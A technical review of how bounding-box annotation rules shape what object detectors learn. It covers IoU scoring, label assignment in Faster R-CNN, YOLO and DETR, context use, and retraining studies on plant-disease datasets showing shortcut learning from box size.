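# How bounding-box annotation leads object detectors to learn shortcuts, and what that does to robustness

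## What detectors are trained on, and what counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (Wang, 2026) examines 3,288 grape photographs in which 11,995 boxes mark six diseases. Annotators boxed the lesion for five of the diseases, and the median box covers between 0.57% and 8.12% of the image, depending on the disease. For the sixth, mosaic virus, they mostly boxed the whole leaf, and the median box covers 43%. Every box encloses a real sign of disease, yet a detector Wang trained on them predicted grape mosaic virus in photographs of cassava, maize and tomato.

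An object detector is a model that takes an image and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has four numbers (two for a corner, two for width and height), a class, such as "black rot", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list can be empty or very long, since the number of objects varies from image to image. A recognition classifier only names what is shown in an image, or in a region already cropped from one, and draws no box.

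Authors often blur classification and detection. Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, point out that several grape studies call their method disease detection although its final output is a single class label. The distinction matters here because boxes affect a classifier only if someone used them to crop its input, whereas a detector has to reproduce the annotated box as well as the class label.

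### From image labels to masks

Annotators can describe the same object in more or less detail:

- An image-level label records that a class is present, without its location.
- A point marks one spot on each object, which gives the number of objects and their rough positions.
- A box adds the object's extent, as a rectangle that nearly always takes in some background at the corners.
- A mask marks every pixel that belongs to the object.

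A detailed annotation can be converted automatically into a less detailed one. The smallest rectangle around a mask gives a box, and a box's class gives an image-level label. Adding detail requires either more human work or a model's prediction, for instance one based on a class activation map, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's output.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had human annotators first put a point on everything that might belong to a given class. They did this in three passes, so that later annotators could add what earlier ones had overlooked. Other annotators then drew a tight box for each point, so an object without a point never got a box. Finally, at least 11 people voted on the class of each box.

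Models are also better at recognising that something is present than at locating it. *RipBench* (Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues, 2026) provides image-level labels, boxes and masks on the same 51,011 video frames of beaches, marking rip currents (narrow flows that run out to sea). On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises misses more than false alarms, the best classifier reached 0.93, the best detector 0.72, and the best model for outlining individual currents 0.66.

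### Scoring a box

To score a detector, one first has to decide when a predicted box counts as having found an annotated one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A detection commonly counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5.

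Two drawing rules might produce different annotated boxes for the same object, one 100 pixels square and the other 50 pixels square. The small box has the same centre as the large one and 25% of its area. It lies inside the large box, so the two share 2,500 pixels and together cover 10,000, which gives an IoU of 0.25. A detector that reproduces the large box exactly is perfect under the first rule, but under the second its detection counts as a false alarm and the small box counts as missed.

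When one box lies inside another, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. The outer box therefore meets a threshold of 0.5 only if its area is at most twice that of the inner box. If the two have the same centre and proportions, the outer box's sides can be up to about 1.41 times as long, which leaves a margin of roughly 20 pixels on each side of the 100-pixel box. At a threshold of 0.75, the margin falls to about 8 pixels.

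Given a matching rule, recall is the share of annotated boxes that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that match an annotated box. Wang's test images contain 446 boxes of black rot. One detector found 420 of them and drew 36 more black rot boxes on what the annotators had treated as background. Its recall was 420/446, or 94%, and its precision was 420/456, or 92%. On powdery mildew, the same detector had a recall of 77% and a precision of only about 60%.

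Precision is a reliable measure only if the annotators boxed everything they should have. In one vineyard dataset used by Canoski and colleagues, many visible symptoms had no box, so a detector that correctly found them would have been charged with false positives. They dropped detection for that dataset and instead cropped the 13,852 boxed regions for use with classifiers, the best of which was 91% accurate.

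The black rot figures also depend on the confidence threshold, which Wang set at 0.25. Detections that score below it are discarded. Raising the threshold never raises recall and often lowers it, but it usually improves precision because it removes doubtful detections. Plotting precision against recall as the threshold varies gives a curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under that curve for one class. The mean over classes is mAP. AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while AP50-95 averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so boxes that fit the object more closely score higher.

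AP can depend heavily on the rules for drawing boxes. Wang's detector had an AP50-95 of 0.76 for mosaic virus when scored against the original test boxes. With the same detector and photographs, AP fell to 0 when those boxes were cropped to the central quarter of their area.

Human annotators often don't agree closely enough to meet the stricter IoU threshold, so the stricter score is not necessarily the better measure. Dumitriu and colleagues had two experts re-annotate 400 of each other's rip-current frames without seeing the existing labels. Their boxes had a median IoU of 0.805. Across upright boxes, tilted boxes and masks, 95–98% of the matched pairs cleared 0.5, but only 52–68% cleared 0.75. At the stricter threshold, a detector can therefore lose points for matching one expert's boxes when the other's are used as ground truth. Rip currents have unusually vague edges, so two people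 boxing cars would presumably agree more closely.

### Wrong boxes and different rules

A box might differ from the one somebody else would have drawn because of an annotation error or an annotation choice. An annotation error is a box that is missing, misplaced or given the wrong class by the dataset's own rule. An annotation choice is a correct box that follows one of several defensible rules.

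Errors are common in well-known datasets. Penquitt and colleagues compared their new annotations with the originals in four of them: COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday scenes, and KITTI and Cityscapes, which show streets. Percentages in the table are relative to the original number of boxes. The first figure in each cell covers all objects, and the second covers only those that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose class the annotators largely agreed on.

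| Dataset | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1% / 7.3% | 21.0% / 9.5% | 0.7% / 0.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% / 2.4% | 18.1% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 1.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% / 2.4% | 7.0% / 4.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% / 3.6% | 3.8% / 2.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Some of the "missing" boxes were left out on purpose. KITTI's creators marked certain regions as "don't care", and COCO's sometimes used one annotation for a whole group, while Penquitt and colleagues labelled the objects in those areas too. KITTI's 57.4% is therefore not a rate of careless omissions. The second figures, which leave out small objects, are probably closer to the rate of plain error, but they still reflect some differences in convention.

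Street scenes often require annotators to choose between reasonable boxes. When a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, one annotator might box the visible torso and another the whole estimated body. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a written rule for such cases that includes the reason for it. Under this rule, annotators box the full estimated body, down to the feet, because software that predicts the pedestrian's path needs the point of contact with the ground. A system with another purpose could reasonably use boxes around only the visible torso.

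Cyclists are another case. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) shows that the driving datasets Waymo and nuImages treat rider and bicycle as one object, while Cityscapes gives each its own box. *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (Liao, Acuna and colleagues, 2024) is about converting annotations from one such convention to another. Its project page asks readers to find the labelling errors in six cyclist images from these datasets, but the images contain no errors.

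Annotation errors and deliberate choices also occur together. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares thermal-camera datasets in which some annotators chose to box only the drone's body, while others included the arms and the blurred propellers. A few boxes barely touch the drone or miss it altogether, which is an error under any labeling rule.

How much an annotation rule matters depends on how much it changes the boxes. Dumitriu and colleagues released two sets of boxes for their rip currents, one drawn tightly round the parts the annotator was confident about and the other made of rectangles round the full masks. The mask rectangles cover 20% more area at the median, most of it ordinary water. The median IoU between the two sets is 0.82, so changing the rule moved the boxes about as much as changing the expert did, and neither set consistently gave better detectors.

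The grape boxes differ far more, with the median mosaic virus box 76 times the size of the median black rot box. Each rule is still defensible, since mosaic virus mottles the whole leaf and black rot makes small round spots. The annotators did not always follow the leaf rule, as 28% of the mosaic virus boxes cover less than a tenth of the image. A search for wrong boxes would find nothing to correct here, so any trouble has to come from what a model can learn from correct boxes.

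### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change, because it relies on something other than what people meant the model to use. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when position no longer matches shape, because it had learned to classify by position.

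Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define shortcuts formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A task maps a set of input features $F_{\text{input}}$ to a set of target features $F_{\text{target}}$, and only some of the inputs, $F_{\text{relevant}}\subseteq F_{\text{input}}$, are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between a target and an input outside $F_{\text{relevant}}$ is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The correlation may exist in the world, as with waterbirds and water, or it may come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird photograph carries a photographer's signature.

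Shortcuts differ from label noise and class imbalance. Label noise means that some labels are wrong, but the network learned the shortcut even though every star and moon was labelled correctly. Class imbalance means that some classes have many more examples than others, which tends to push a model towards the frequent ones. It cannot explain why a detector over-reports mosaic virus, the rarest class in Wang's data at under 5% of the boxes.

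Useful context is harder to separate from shortcuts. Context is everything in the image apart from the object itself, and it often carries real information about what the object is. For Steinmann and colleagues, whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The water behind a bird is spurious if the aim is to sort birds by anatomy, but relevant if the aim is to sort them by habitat, in which case the shape of the beak is spurious. So you can't identify a shortcut from the image alone. Somebody has to specify what the model is for, and whether the relation between the feature and the label will hold where people use the model.

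An in-distribution test, which uses held-out images from the same source as the training images, cannot reveal a shortcut. In the toy example, at least three rules fit the data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). If two rules give the same answer on every image the source can produce, they also give the same answer on every held-out image, so a larger test set does not help. Even if position matched the class in only 95% of images, a model that used position alone would score 95%, and the score would not show which rule it used.

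Bounding boxes create a second version of the problem for detectors, because the test boxes normally follow the same drawing rule as the training boxes. If a detector learns to associate a class with a side effect of that rule, such as how much leaf the box includes, the association raises its test score.

A distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, can expose a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that found pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good test of this kind needs a clear shift and a well-defined right answer. Wang's photographs of other crops meet both conditions. They are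 a negative control, a set of images known not to contain the target, so every grape disease the detector reports in them is a false positive.

A collapse in accuracy on new data does not prove that a detector learned a shortcut. Canoski and colleagues trained a detector on one set of mildew photographs, where it reached an mAP50 of 0.755, but it scored only 0.0016 on another dataset with the same two diseases. When they swapped the training and test datasets, the score fell from 0.371 to 0.0010. The photographs differed in distance, lighting and grape variety. The boxes also differed, since one team had boxed the symptoms directly, while the other dataset's boxes were rectangles around hand-traced outlines. The detector may have relied on a shortcut, the new images may have been too unfamiliar, or it may have found some of the mildew but drawn boxes that were scored as misses under the other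 dataset's annotation rule. Isolating the effect of the boxes requires counterfactual retraining, which means training the detector again on the same images with only the way the boxes are drawn changed.

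## How a drawn box becomes a training signal

A detector makes hundreds or thousands of predictions for every training image, most of them in places with no object, while the image may have only three or four annotated boxes. A rule called label assignment uses those boxes to give the predictions their targets. It determines which predictions should match a given box (the positives), which should indicate no object (the negatives), and which to leave out. A loss function then measures how far each remaining prediction is from its target, and training adjusts the network to reduce that loss.

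A drawn box therefore sorts the predictions into positives and negatives, which trains the class score, and sets the four numbers that the positives should output. Both steps work differently in different types of detector.

### Two-stage detectors

Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage detector. Its backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the image around it. At every cell, a region proposal network takes several preset boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors, and estimates whether each contains an object of any class.

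In *Faster R-CNN* (2015), an anchor is positive if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7, or if it overlaps that box more than any other anchor does. Any other anchor is negative if its IoU is below 0.3 with every annotated box. The remaining anchors play no part in the loss, which is

$$L=\frac{1}{N_{cls}}\sum_i L_{cls}(p_i,p_i^*)+\frac{\lambda}{N_{reg}}\sum_i p_i^*\,L_{reg}(t_i,t_i^*)$$

$p_i$ is the predicted probability that anchor $i$ contains an object, and $p_i^*$ is 1 for a positive anchor and 0 for a negative one. The classification term is $-\log p_i$ for positives and $-\log(1-p_i)$ for negatives. The four numbers in $t_i$ shift and resize the anchor, and $t_i^*$ holds the values that would turn it into the annotated box. $L_{reg}$ is the smooth L1 loss, which grows with the square of small errors but linearly with large ones. The constants $N_{cls}$, $N_{reg}$ and $\lambda$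 balance the two terms. Because $p_i^*$ multiplies the box term, negatives contribute only to the classification term.

Negative anchors vastly outnumber positive ones, so training uses a random sample. *Defect Detection from UAV Images based on Region-Based CNNs* (2018) gives the usual sample size as 256 anchors per image, at most half of them positive.

The rule for what annotators box can reverse an anchor's training target. A lesion-sized anchor on a diseased leaf is positive if the annotators boxed that lesion. If they boxed the whole leaf, the same anchor fills far less than 30% of the box and is negative.

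The second stage crops the part of the feature map under each promising proposal and gives it a class. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) describes the usual thresholds. A region with an IoU above 0.5 counts as foreground, and Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, took its background regions from those whose best IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5. Training aims for three background regions to each foreground one. As *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) explains, the classifier chooses among $K+1$ classes, the extra one being background, and a second output refines the box:

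$$L=-\log q_c+[c\neq 0]\,L_{reg}$$

where $q_c$ is the probability given to the correct class $c$, and $c=0$ means background.

The class score can depend on pixels outside the proposal, because the detector crops features rather than pixels. Each feature has a receptive field, the patch of the input image that can affect its value. If layer $l$ has a filter $k_l$ pixels wide and moves it in steps of $s_l$, the width $r_l$ of the receptive field and the spacing $j_l$ between neighbouring cells grow as

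$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,j_{l-1},\qquad j_l=j_{l-1}\,s_l,\qquad r_0=j_0=1$$

When a 3 × 3 convolution and a 2 × 2 pooling layer that halves the grid are applied twice in turn, each cell's receptive field, the patch of image it draws on, grows from 3 to 4 to 8 to 10 pixels wide. Neighbouring cells end up 4 pixels apart, so each cell draws on about 3 pixels beyond its own 4-pixel square on every side. Real backbones have dozens of layers, and their receptive fields can span much of the image. The original R-CNN cropped the image before computing any features, so nothing outside the crop could affect its class score.

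### One-stage detectors

One-stage detectors skip the proposals. The best-known are the YOLO models, now mostly from the company Ultralytics. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version that predicts from three grids with strides (the spacing between cells) of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. On a 640 × 640 image, the grids have 6,400, 1,600 and 400 cells. Each of these 8,400 cells outputs one box and a score for every class.

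Earlier one-stage detectors often chose positives by geometry. With centre sampling, every cell in a central region of the annotated box is positive. YOLO26 instead uses a method that Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2021) introduced in *TOOD*. Only cells whose centre lies inside the annotated box are eligible, and the method ranks them by

$$t=s^{\alpha}\,u^{\beta}$$

where $s$ is the score the cell currently gives to the correct class and $u$ is the IoU between its currently predicted box and the annotated one. The $k$ highest-ranked cells become positives and all other cells negatives. With the recommended $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=6$, overlap matters a great deal: if two cells have the same class score, one with an IoU of 0.9 ranks about 11 times as high as one with 0.6.

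Feng and colleagues measured an AP of 40.3 on COCO for this method, compared with 37.3 for centre sampling and 36.5 for an older rule based on anchor IoU, all with the same backbone. They used $k=13$, but the full detector's AP stayed between 42.0 and 42.5 for values from 5 to 21.

YOLO26 applies the ranking in two output branches. The first takes the top 10 cells for each box. The second shortlists 7 and keeps one, so that it learns to report each object once. These numbers are adjustable, and *Toward Optimal Adenovirus Detection Using YOLO26* (2026) raises the first branch's 10 to 15 for virus boxes 60 pixels square.

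Leaving out normalising constants, the loss for either branch is

$$L_{cls}=\sum_{j}\sum_{c}\text{BCE}(s_{jc},y_{jc})$$

$$L_{box}=\sum_{i\in\text{pos}}\hat t_i\left[\lambda_1\bigl(1-\text{CIoU}(b_i,g_i)\bigr)+\lambda_2\lVert b_i-g_i\rVert_1\right]$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, $-y\log s-(1-y)\log(1-s)$. The classification sum runs over every cell $j$ and class $c$. The target $y$ for a positive cell's own class is $\hat t$, a rescaled version of $t$. Every other target is 0. The rescaling sets the target of each box's best cell to the highest IoU among that box's positives. In the box term, $b_i$ is the predicted box and $g_i$ the annotated one. CIoU is IoU with penalties for misplaced centres and wrong proportions, and the last term is the sum of the absolute errors in the box coordinates.

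With centre sampling, the drawn box alone determines the positives. The ranking rule also uses the network's predictions, so cells that already score highly for the class are more likely to remain positives. If those scores rely on a shortcut, the assignment could reinforce it. This follows from the formula for $t$, but Feng and colleagues did not test it.

A one-stage detector does not crop its features, so any pixel in a cell's receptive field can influence that cell's class score, even if the pixel lies outside the annotated box.

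### Transformer detectors

DETR, the first transformer detector, starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called queries. Each query gathers information from the image features through attention, then outputs one box and one set of class probabilities, including one for "no object".

Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the cheapest one-to-one pairing, assigns a different query to each annotated box. For $n$ boxes it picks the pairing

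$$\hat\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[-\hat p_{\sigma(i)}(c_i)+L_{box}(b_i,\hat b_{\sigma(i)})\right]$$

where $c_i$ and $b_i$ are the class and coordinates of annotated box $i$, and the hats mark predictions. A pairing is cheap if the query already gives a high probability to the right class and a box close to the annotated one. The loss over the matched and unmatched queries is then

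$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[-\log\hat p_{\hat\sigma(i)}(c_i)+L_{box}(b_i,\hat b_{\hat\sigma(i)})\right]-w\sum_{j\,\text{unmatched}}\log\hat p_j(\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ means "no object" and $w$ is a small weight that stops the many unmatched queries from dominating. $L_{box}$ combines absolute coordinate errors with $1-\text{GIoU}$, a variant of IoU that still gives a useful signal when two boxes don't overlap.

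Each box gets exactly one positive query, however large the box is. In a model with 300 queries and an image with four boxes, the other 296 queries learn to output "no object". Some successors give each box extra positive queries during training. Jocher and colleagues mention H-DETR, Group DETR and DN-DETR. DN-DETR feeds distorted copies of the annotated boxes into the model as additional queries.

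DETR's attention covers the whole feature map, so every pixel can influence every class score. Deformable DETR samples only a few locations per query, but each sampled feature has a wide receptive field.

### A wide box and a narrow box

Drawn as squares on a 640 × 640 image, Wang's median boxes for mosaic virus (43% of the image) and black rot (0.57%) would be about 420 and 48 pixels wide. On the stride-8 grid, the wide box contains about 2,750 cell centres (43% of 6,400) and the narrow one about 36. The assignment rule determines how much of that difference reaches the loss:

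| Assignment rule | Positives, wide box | Positives, narrow box |
|---|---|---|
| Every stride-8 cell in the box | 2,750 | 36 |
| Stride-8 cells in the central quarter of its area | 690 | 9 |
| Anchors of the box's exact size every 16 pixels, IoU above 0.7 | 46 | 1 |
| Top 10 by rank | 10 | 10 |
| One-to-one matching | 1 | 1 |

Centre sampling reduces both counts but leaves their ratio at about 76 to 1. Many detectors narrow the ratio by assigning large boxes to coarser grids. On the stride-32 grid, the wide box contains only about 170 cells. Top-k assignment removes the difference if each box has at least $k$ eligible cells.

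The top-10 rule can even reverse the difference when the drawing rule changes the number of boxes. A leaf with 20 boxed lesions can supply 200 positives, but the same leaf with one box around it supplies only 10. Mosaic virus has the fewest boxes in Wang's data, so it would supply the fewest positives even though its boxes are large.

The two boxes still differ in the share of their cells that count as positive. Over all three grids, the wide box contains about 3,600 cells and the narrow one about 48, so ten positives make up 0.3% of the cells in the wide box and 21% of those in the narrow one. The other cells get a target of 0 even though they lie inside a box of the right class, so most of a widely boxed leaf is treated as negative for its own disease during training.

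To rank highly, a cell must also predict the edges of the box. For the wide box, these are about 210 pixels from the centre, so the best cells are probably those whose features reflect the leaf's outline. YOLOv8 through YOLO11 make this selection stricter by limiting each predicted distance to 15 strides. A stride-8 cell can predict edges only up to 120 pixels away, which limits its IoU with the wide box to about 0.33, so the wide box's positives have to come from the coarser grids. YOLO26 has no such limit on distance.

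Box size also affects the confidence the network learns to report, because the best cell's class target equals its IoU. A horizontal error of 4 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.98 for the wide box but only 0.85 for the narrow one. If pixel errors were equal, the network would learn to give wide boxes higher scores. In practice, errors on small objects may be smaller, so the real gap could be smaller too.

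### Detectors sorted by their access to context

In *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) tested how much detectors use the pixels outside the box. They compared three designs: one that crops the image, like R-CNN; one that crops the feature map, like Faster R-CNN; and one that doesn't crop, like YOLO.

They built a dataset of 6,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 2,000 images each for training, validation and testing. Every image had four quadrants. The top left held the object to recognise, a pullover or a shirt, and the other three were either black or held items such as coats, bags and sandals. They varied how well these neighbours predicted the class, and trained a small version of each design five times per setting. The table gives mean accuracy in percent:

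| Neighbouring items | Crops the image | Crops the features | No cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Typical of the class 75% of the time | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Always typical of the class | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Always typical in training, swapped in the test | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The last two rows clearly show a shortcut. With reliable neighbours, the two designs with access to context were almost perfect on an in-distribution test. When Kayhan and van Gemert swapped the neighbours, both designs got nearly every answer wrong, although the pullovers and shirts were still clearly visible.

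The result for cropped features is especially striking because the networks had only two 3 × 3 convolutions and two pooling layers. If the pooling was the usual 2 × 2 kind, these are the layers in the receptive-field calculation above, and features at the edge of the crop extended only a few pixels into the neighbouring quadrants, which was evidently enough to identify the class.

The toy task favoured context because pullovers and shirts look alike, the neighbours were easier to tell apart, and the surroundings predicted the class perfectly, which real surroundings seldom do. Kayhan and van Gemert therefore also tested an R-CNN variant, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on COCO photographs. They blacked out everything outside an object's box and then gradually restored the background. In a second test, they hid the object and gradually restored it.

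Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 were most accurate with 100 pixels of background on each side of the object, at 90.2% and 87% respectively. Without any background, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell 61% on bottles, and YOLOv3's fell more than 65% on baseball gloves, handbags and books. YOLOv3 did better on cats, beds and giraffes without their surroundings. Overall, though, it did 4.7% better with the object hidden than with the background hidden. R-CNN's accuracy fell to chance, about 1.3%, when the object was gone.

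These figures understate how much the object matters, because a black rectangle still reveals the object's position, size and proportions. Large black areas also make the images unlike those the detectors were trained on, which may explain some of the drop in performance. The comparison between detectors is rough because they had different backbones and were scored using different criteria for a correct answer.

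Still, both experiments show that information from outside the box reaches the class score unless the detector crops the image first. A tight lesion box therefore doesn't stop a detector from using the area around the lesion. Neither experiment changed how annotators drew the training boxes, so neither shows whether wider boxes make a detector rely more on context.

### How annotation scope could produce a shortcut

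The losses suggest that the scope of the annotation could matter in three ways. A wide box can label background as part of the object, the size of the box can reveal the object's class, and objects without a box count as negatives in training.

**Background labelled as object.** When annotators box only the lesion, predictions on the healthy leaf beside it are mostly negatives, which discourages the network from using healthy tissue as a sign of disease. Boxing the whole leaf partly removes this effect. In Faster R-CNN, the second stage then receives features from the entire leaf, and from any background in the corners of the box, labelled as the disease. In YOLO26, a positive cell may lie on healthy tissue, although most other cells on the leaf are negatives.

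Those negatives may create a different problem. Neighbouring cells on a mottled leaf can look almost identical but have opposite targets. A network could separate them by learning where each cell lies relative to the leaf's edges, which would tie the disease score to the leaf's shape. This route is only an inference from the loss, since no experiment described so far isolates either effect.

When box size correlates with class, a detector can use size to classify. It has to estimate an object's size to draw the box, and the classifier can use the same features. If one disease nearly always has leaf-sized boxes, a leaf-sized region is evidence for that disease, whatever symptoms it shows. In Faster R-CNN, a proposal around a whole leaf usually counts as foreground if the label is mosaic virus. On a leaf with black rot, the same proposal is far larger than the lesion box, with an IoU of about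 0.01, so it is never a positive example of black rot.

The network can therefore lower its training loss by associating large leaf regions with mosaic virus. The false detections on cassava, maize and tomato leaves are consistent with this shortcut, but a detector that had learned to treat mottled or yellowing leaves as mosaic virus could also produce them. Size and class are linked in the training data, but the losses alone are not enough to establish that a detector relies on that link.

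**Unboxed instances are trained as background.** In the code that Ultralytics publishes, the assignment function sets every class target to 0 in any cell without an assigned box. A lesion that the annotators overlooked therefore gets the same targets as bare soil.

When a lesion is left unboxed, the detector is penalised more the more confidently it recognises that lesion. For binary cross-entropy with a target of 0, the gradient with respect to the raw class output equals the predicted score $s$, so an unboxed lesion scored at 0.9 produces a gradient nine times as large as one scored at 0.1. Feng and colleagues' original loss also multiplies each negative's cross-entropy by $s^2$, which makes the loss at 0.9 about 1,800 times the loss at 0.1.

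Missing boxes affect Faster R-CNN less, at least in some versions. Its proposal network trains on only a sample of the anchors, so it often skips objects the annotators missed. In the second stage, a region around an isolated unboxed lesion has an IoU of 0 with every annotated box, so Fast R-CNN's lower limit of 0.1 excludes it from the background examples. An implementation that lowers the limit to 0 can include it. In DETR, a query that detects an unboxed object usually remains unmatched and is trained to predict "no object".

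Annotation scope affects how often this happens. A rule that requires a box around every small lesion gives annotators more to overlook than one that requires a single box per leaf. Very small objects can be left without any positives even when they are annotated. In YOLO11, this can happen when a box is less than 8 pixels wide or high, because it may contain no cell centre. YOLO26 treats such a side as 16 pixels long when determining which cells are eligible. In Jocher and colleagues' comparison, this raised AP on small COCO objects from 29.0 to 29.6.

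Some indirect evidence suggests that missing boxes reduce accuracy. When Jocher and colleagues trained YOLOE-26, a version of YOLO26 that finds objects named in a text prompt, they noticed many unannotated objects in the training images. They used an earlier model to add pseudo-boxes, keeping those with confidence above 0.5 and an IoU below 0.5 with every existing box. AP on LVIS, a benchmark with a very large number of classes, rose from 29.7 to 31.0, the largest gain from any training change they tested apart from the new backbone.

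The pseudo-boxes removed false negatives, but they also gave the model many new positive examples, and Jocher and colleagues attribute the gain to better and more varied training data. Separating the two effects would require a third training run in which the loss neither rewards nor penalises detections of the unannotated objects.

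## Boxing the lesion, the part or the whole object

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Data-centric annotation analysis for plant disease detection*, used counterfactual retraining to test box extent on 5,928 photographs of paprika plants, which show one fruit disease (blossom end rot) and four leaf diseases. They boxed the same photographs under four schemes:

- Local boxes enclose a single lesion or dense patch.
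- Semi-global boxes merge all the local boxes of one disease on the same leaf.
- Global boxes enclose the whole leaf or fruit.
- Symptom-adaptive boxes are local for diseases with sharp edges (blossom end rot, gray mold, spotting disease) and semi-global for those that fade into healthy tissue (powdery mildew and spider mite).

They trained the largest version of YOLOv5 on each scheme with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data takes a turn as the held-out part. The table gives the mean AP50 over the ten runs:

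| Disease | Local | Semi-global | Global | Symptom-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blossom end rot | 93.8 | 91.1 | 86.4 | 93.7 |
| Gray mold | 89.2 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 92.1 |
| Spotting disease | 94.3 | 84.9 | 78.8 | 94.1 |
| Powdery mildew | 68.1 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| Spider mite | 66.0 | 86.0 | 78.9 | 88.5 |
| All diseases (mAP50) | 82.2 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 90.4 |

The mean of 92.1 for gray mold is probably a misprint. Dong and colleagues give the same figure as the maximum of the ten runs, and an overall mean of 90.4 implies a gray mold mean of about 90.

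The annotation scheme mattered more than model size. In single runs, going from the smallest YOLOv5 to the largest, which has 12 times as many parameters, raised mAP50 by 3 to 4 points. The smallest model with symptom-adaptive boxes reached 87.9, higher than the largest model with any other scheme.

### Why the best box differs between diseases

Switching from local to global boxes lowers the score for spotting disease by 15.5 points but raises the score for powdery mildew by 17.4. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the edges of the symptoms. Spotting disease stands out against the green leaf, so annotators can box it consistently and a detector can learn to reproduce the boxes. Powdery mildew fades at the edges and breaks up into small patches, so annotators often can't tell where a patch ends, or whether two neighbouring patches need one box or two. A single box round all the mildew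 on a leaf avoids these decisions.

The box counts help rule out two other explanations, a shortage of examples and crowding. Powdery mildew scores low and has only 1,372 local boxes, compared with 9,525 for spotting disease, but gray mold has just 662 and still scores 89.2. Crowding doesn't fit because spider mite has the lowest local score but only 1.8 local boxes for every semi-global one, compared with 2.4 for spotting disease and about 3.3 for powdery mildew. Vague edges are probably the main reason, although Dong and colleagues infer the annotators' inconsistency from how the symptoms look. Having two people annotate the same leaves independently would test for that inconsistency directly.

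The local and global schemes differ in both the number of boxes (15,316 and 7,518) and their size. The semi-global and global schemes have the same number of boxes for every disease, so comparing them isolates the effect of box size. Extending the box to the whole leaf lowered the score by 6.1 points for spotting disease and 7.1 for spider mite, but by only 0.5 for gray mold and 0.1 for powdery mildew. Perhaps mildew often covers so much of the leaf that the two boxes are nearly the same.

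Most of the symptom-adaptive scheme's advantage comes from picking the better rule for each disease. Taking the higher of the local and semi-global scores in each row gives a mean of 89.8. That leaves about 0.6 points of the 4-point gain over semi-global boxes that training on the mixture could explain. The mixture also makes box size a clue to the disease, and the test set contains the same clue.

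### What the activation maps show

Dong and colleagues also compared detectors trained under the local, semi-global and global schemes using Eigen-CAM, which maps where the dominant pattern of activity in a layer is strongest. They used one example each of gray mold, powdery mildew and spider mite. Early layers responded to leaf edges and veins under every scheme. Near the output, the detector trained on local boxes had scattered hot spots, which they interpret as a focus on individual lesions. The detector trained on global boxes showed little activation near the output, and they conclude that it focuses too little on the lesions and may miss small ones.

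This fits the idea that wide boxes weaken the link between a disease label and its symptoms, but the evidence is thin because there are only three examples and Eigen-CAM does not measure how much a region contributes to the class score. The detector trained on global boxes still reached an AP50 of 79 to 86 for each disease, so it was clearly using something in the image. Covering first the lesions and then the healthy tissue in the test photographs would show which its scores depend on.

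### Wheat seedlings

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A method for small-sized wheat seedlings detection*, compared boxes round part of a seedling with boxes round the whole plant, using overhead drone photographs taken 30 days after sowing. A global box spans both leaves from end to end, and much of it is bare soil. A local box is centred on the stem and covers about a third of that length. A standard YOLOv5 reached an AP50 of 66.5 with local boxes and 60.2 with global ones.

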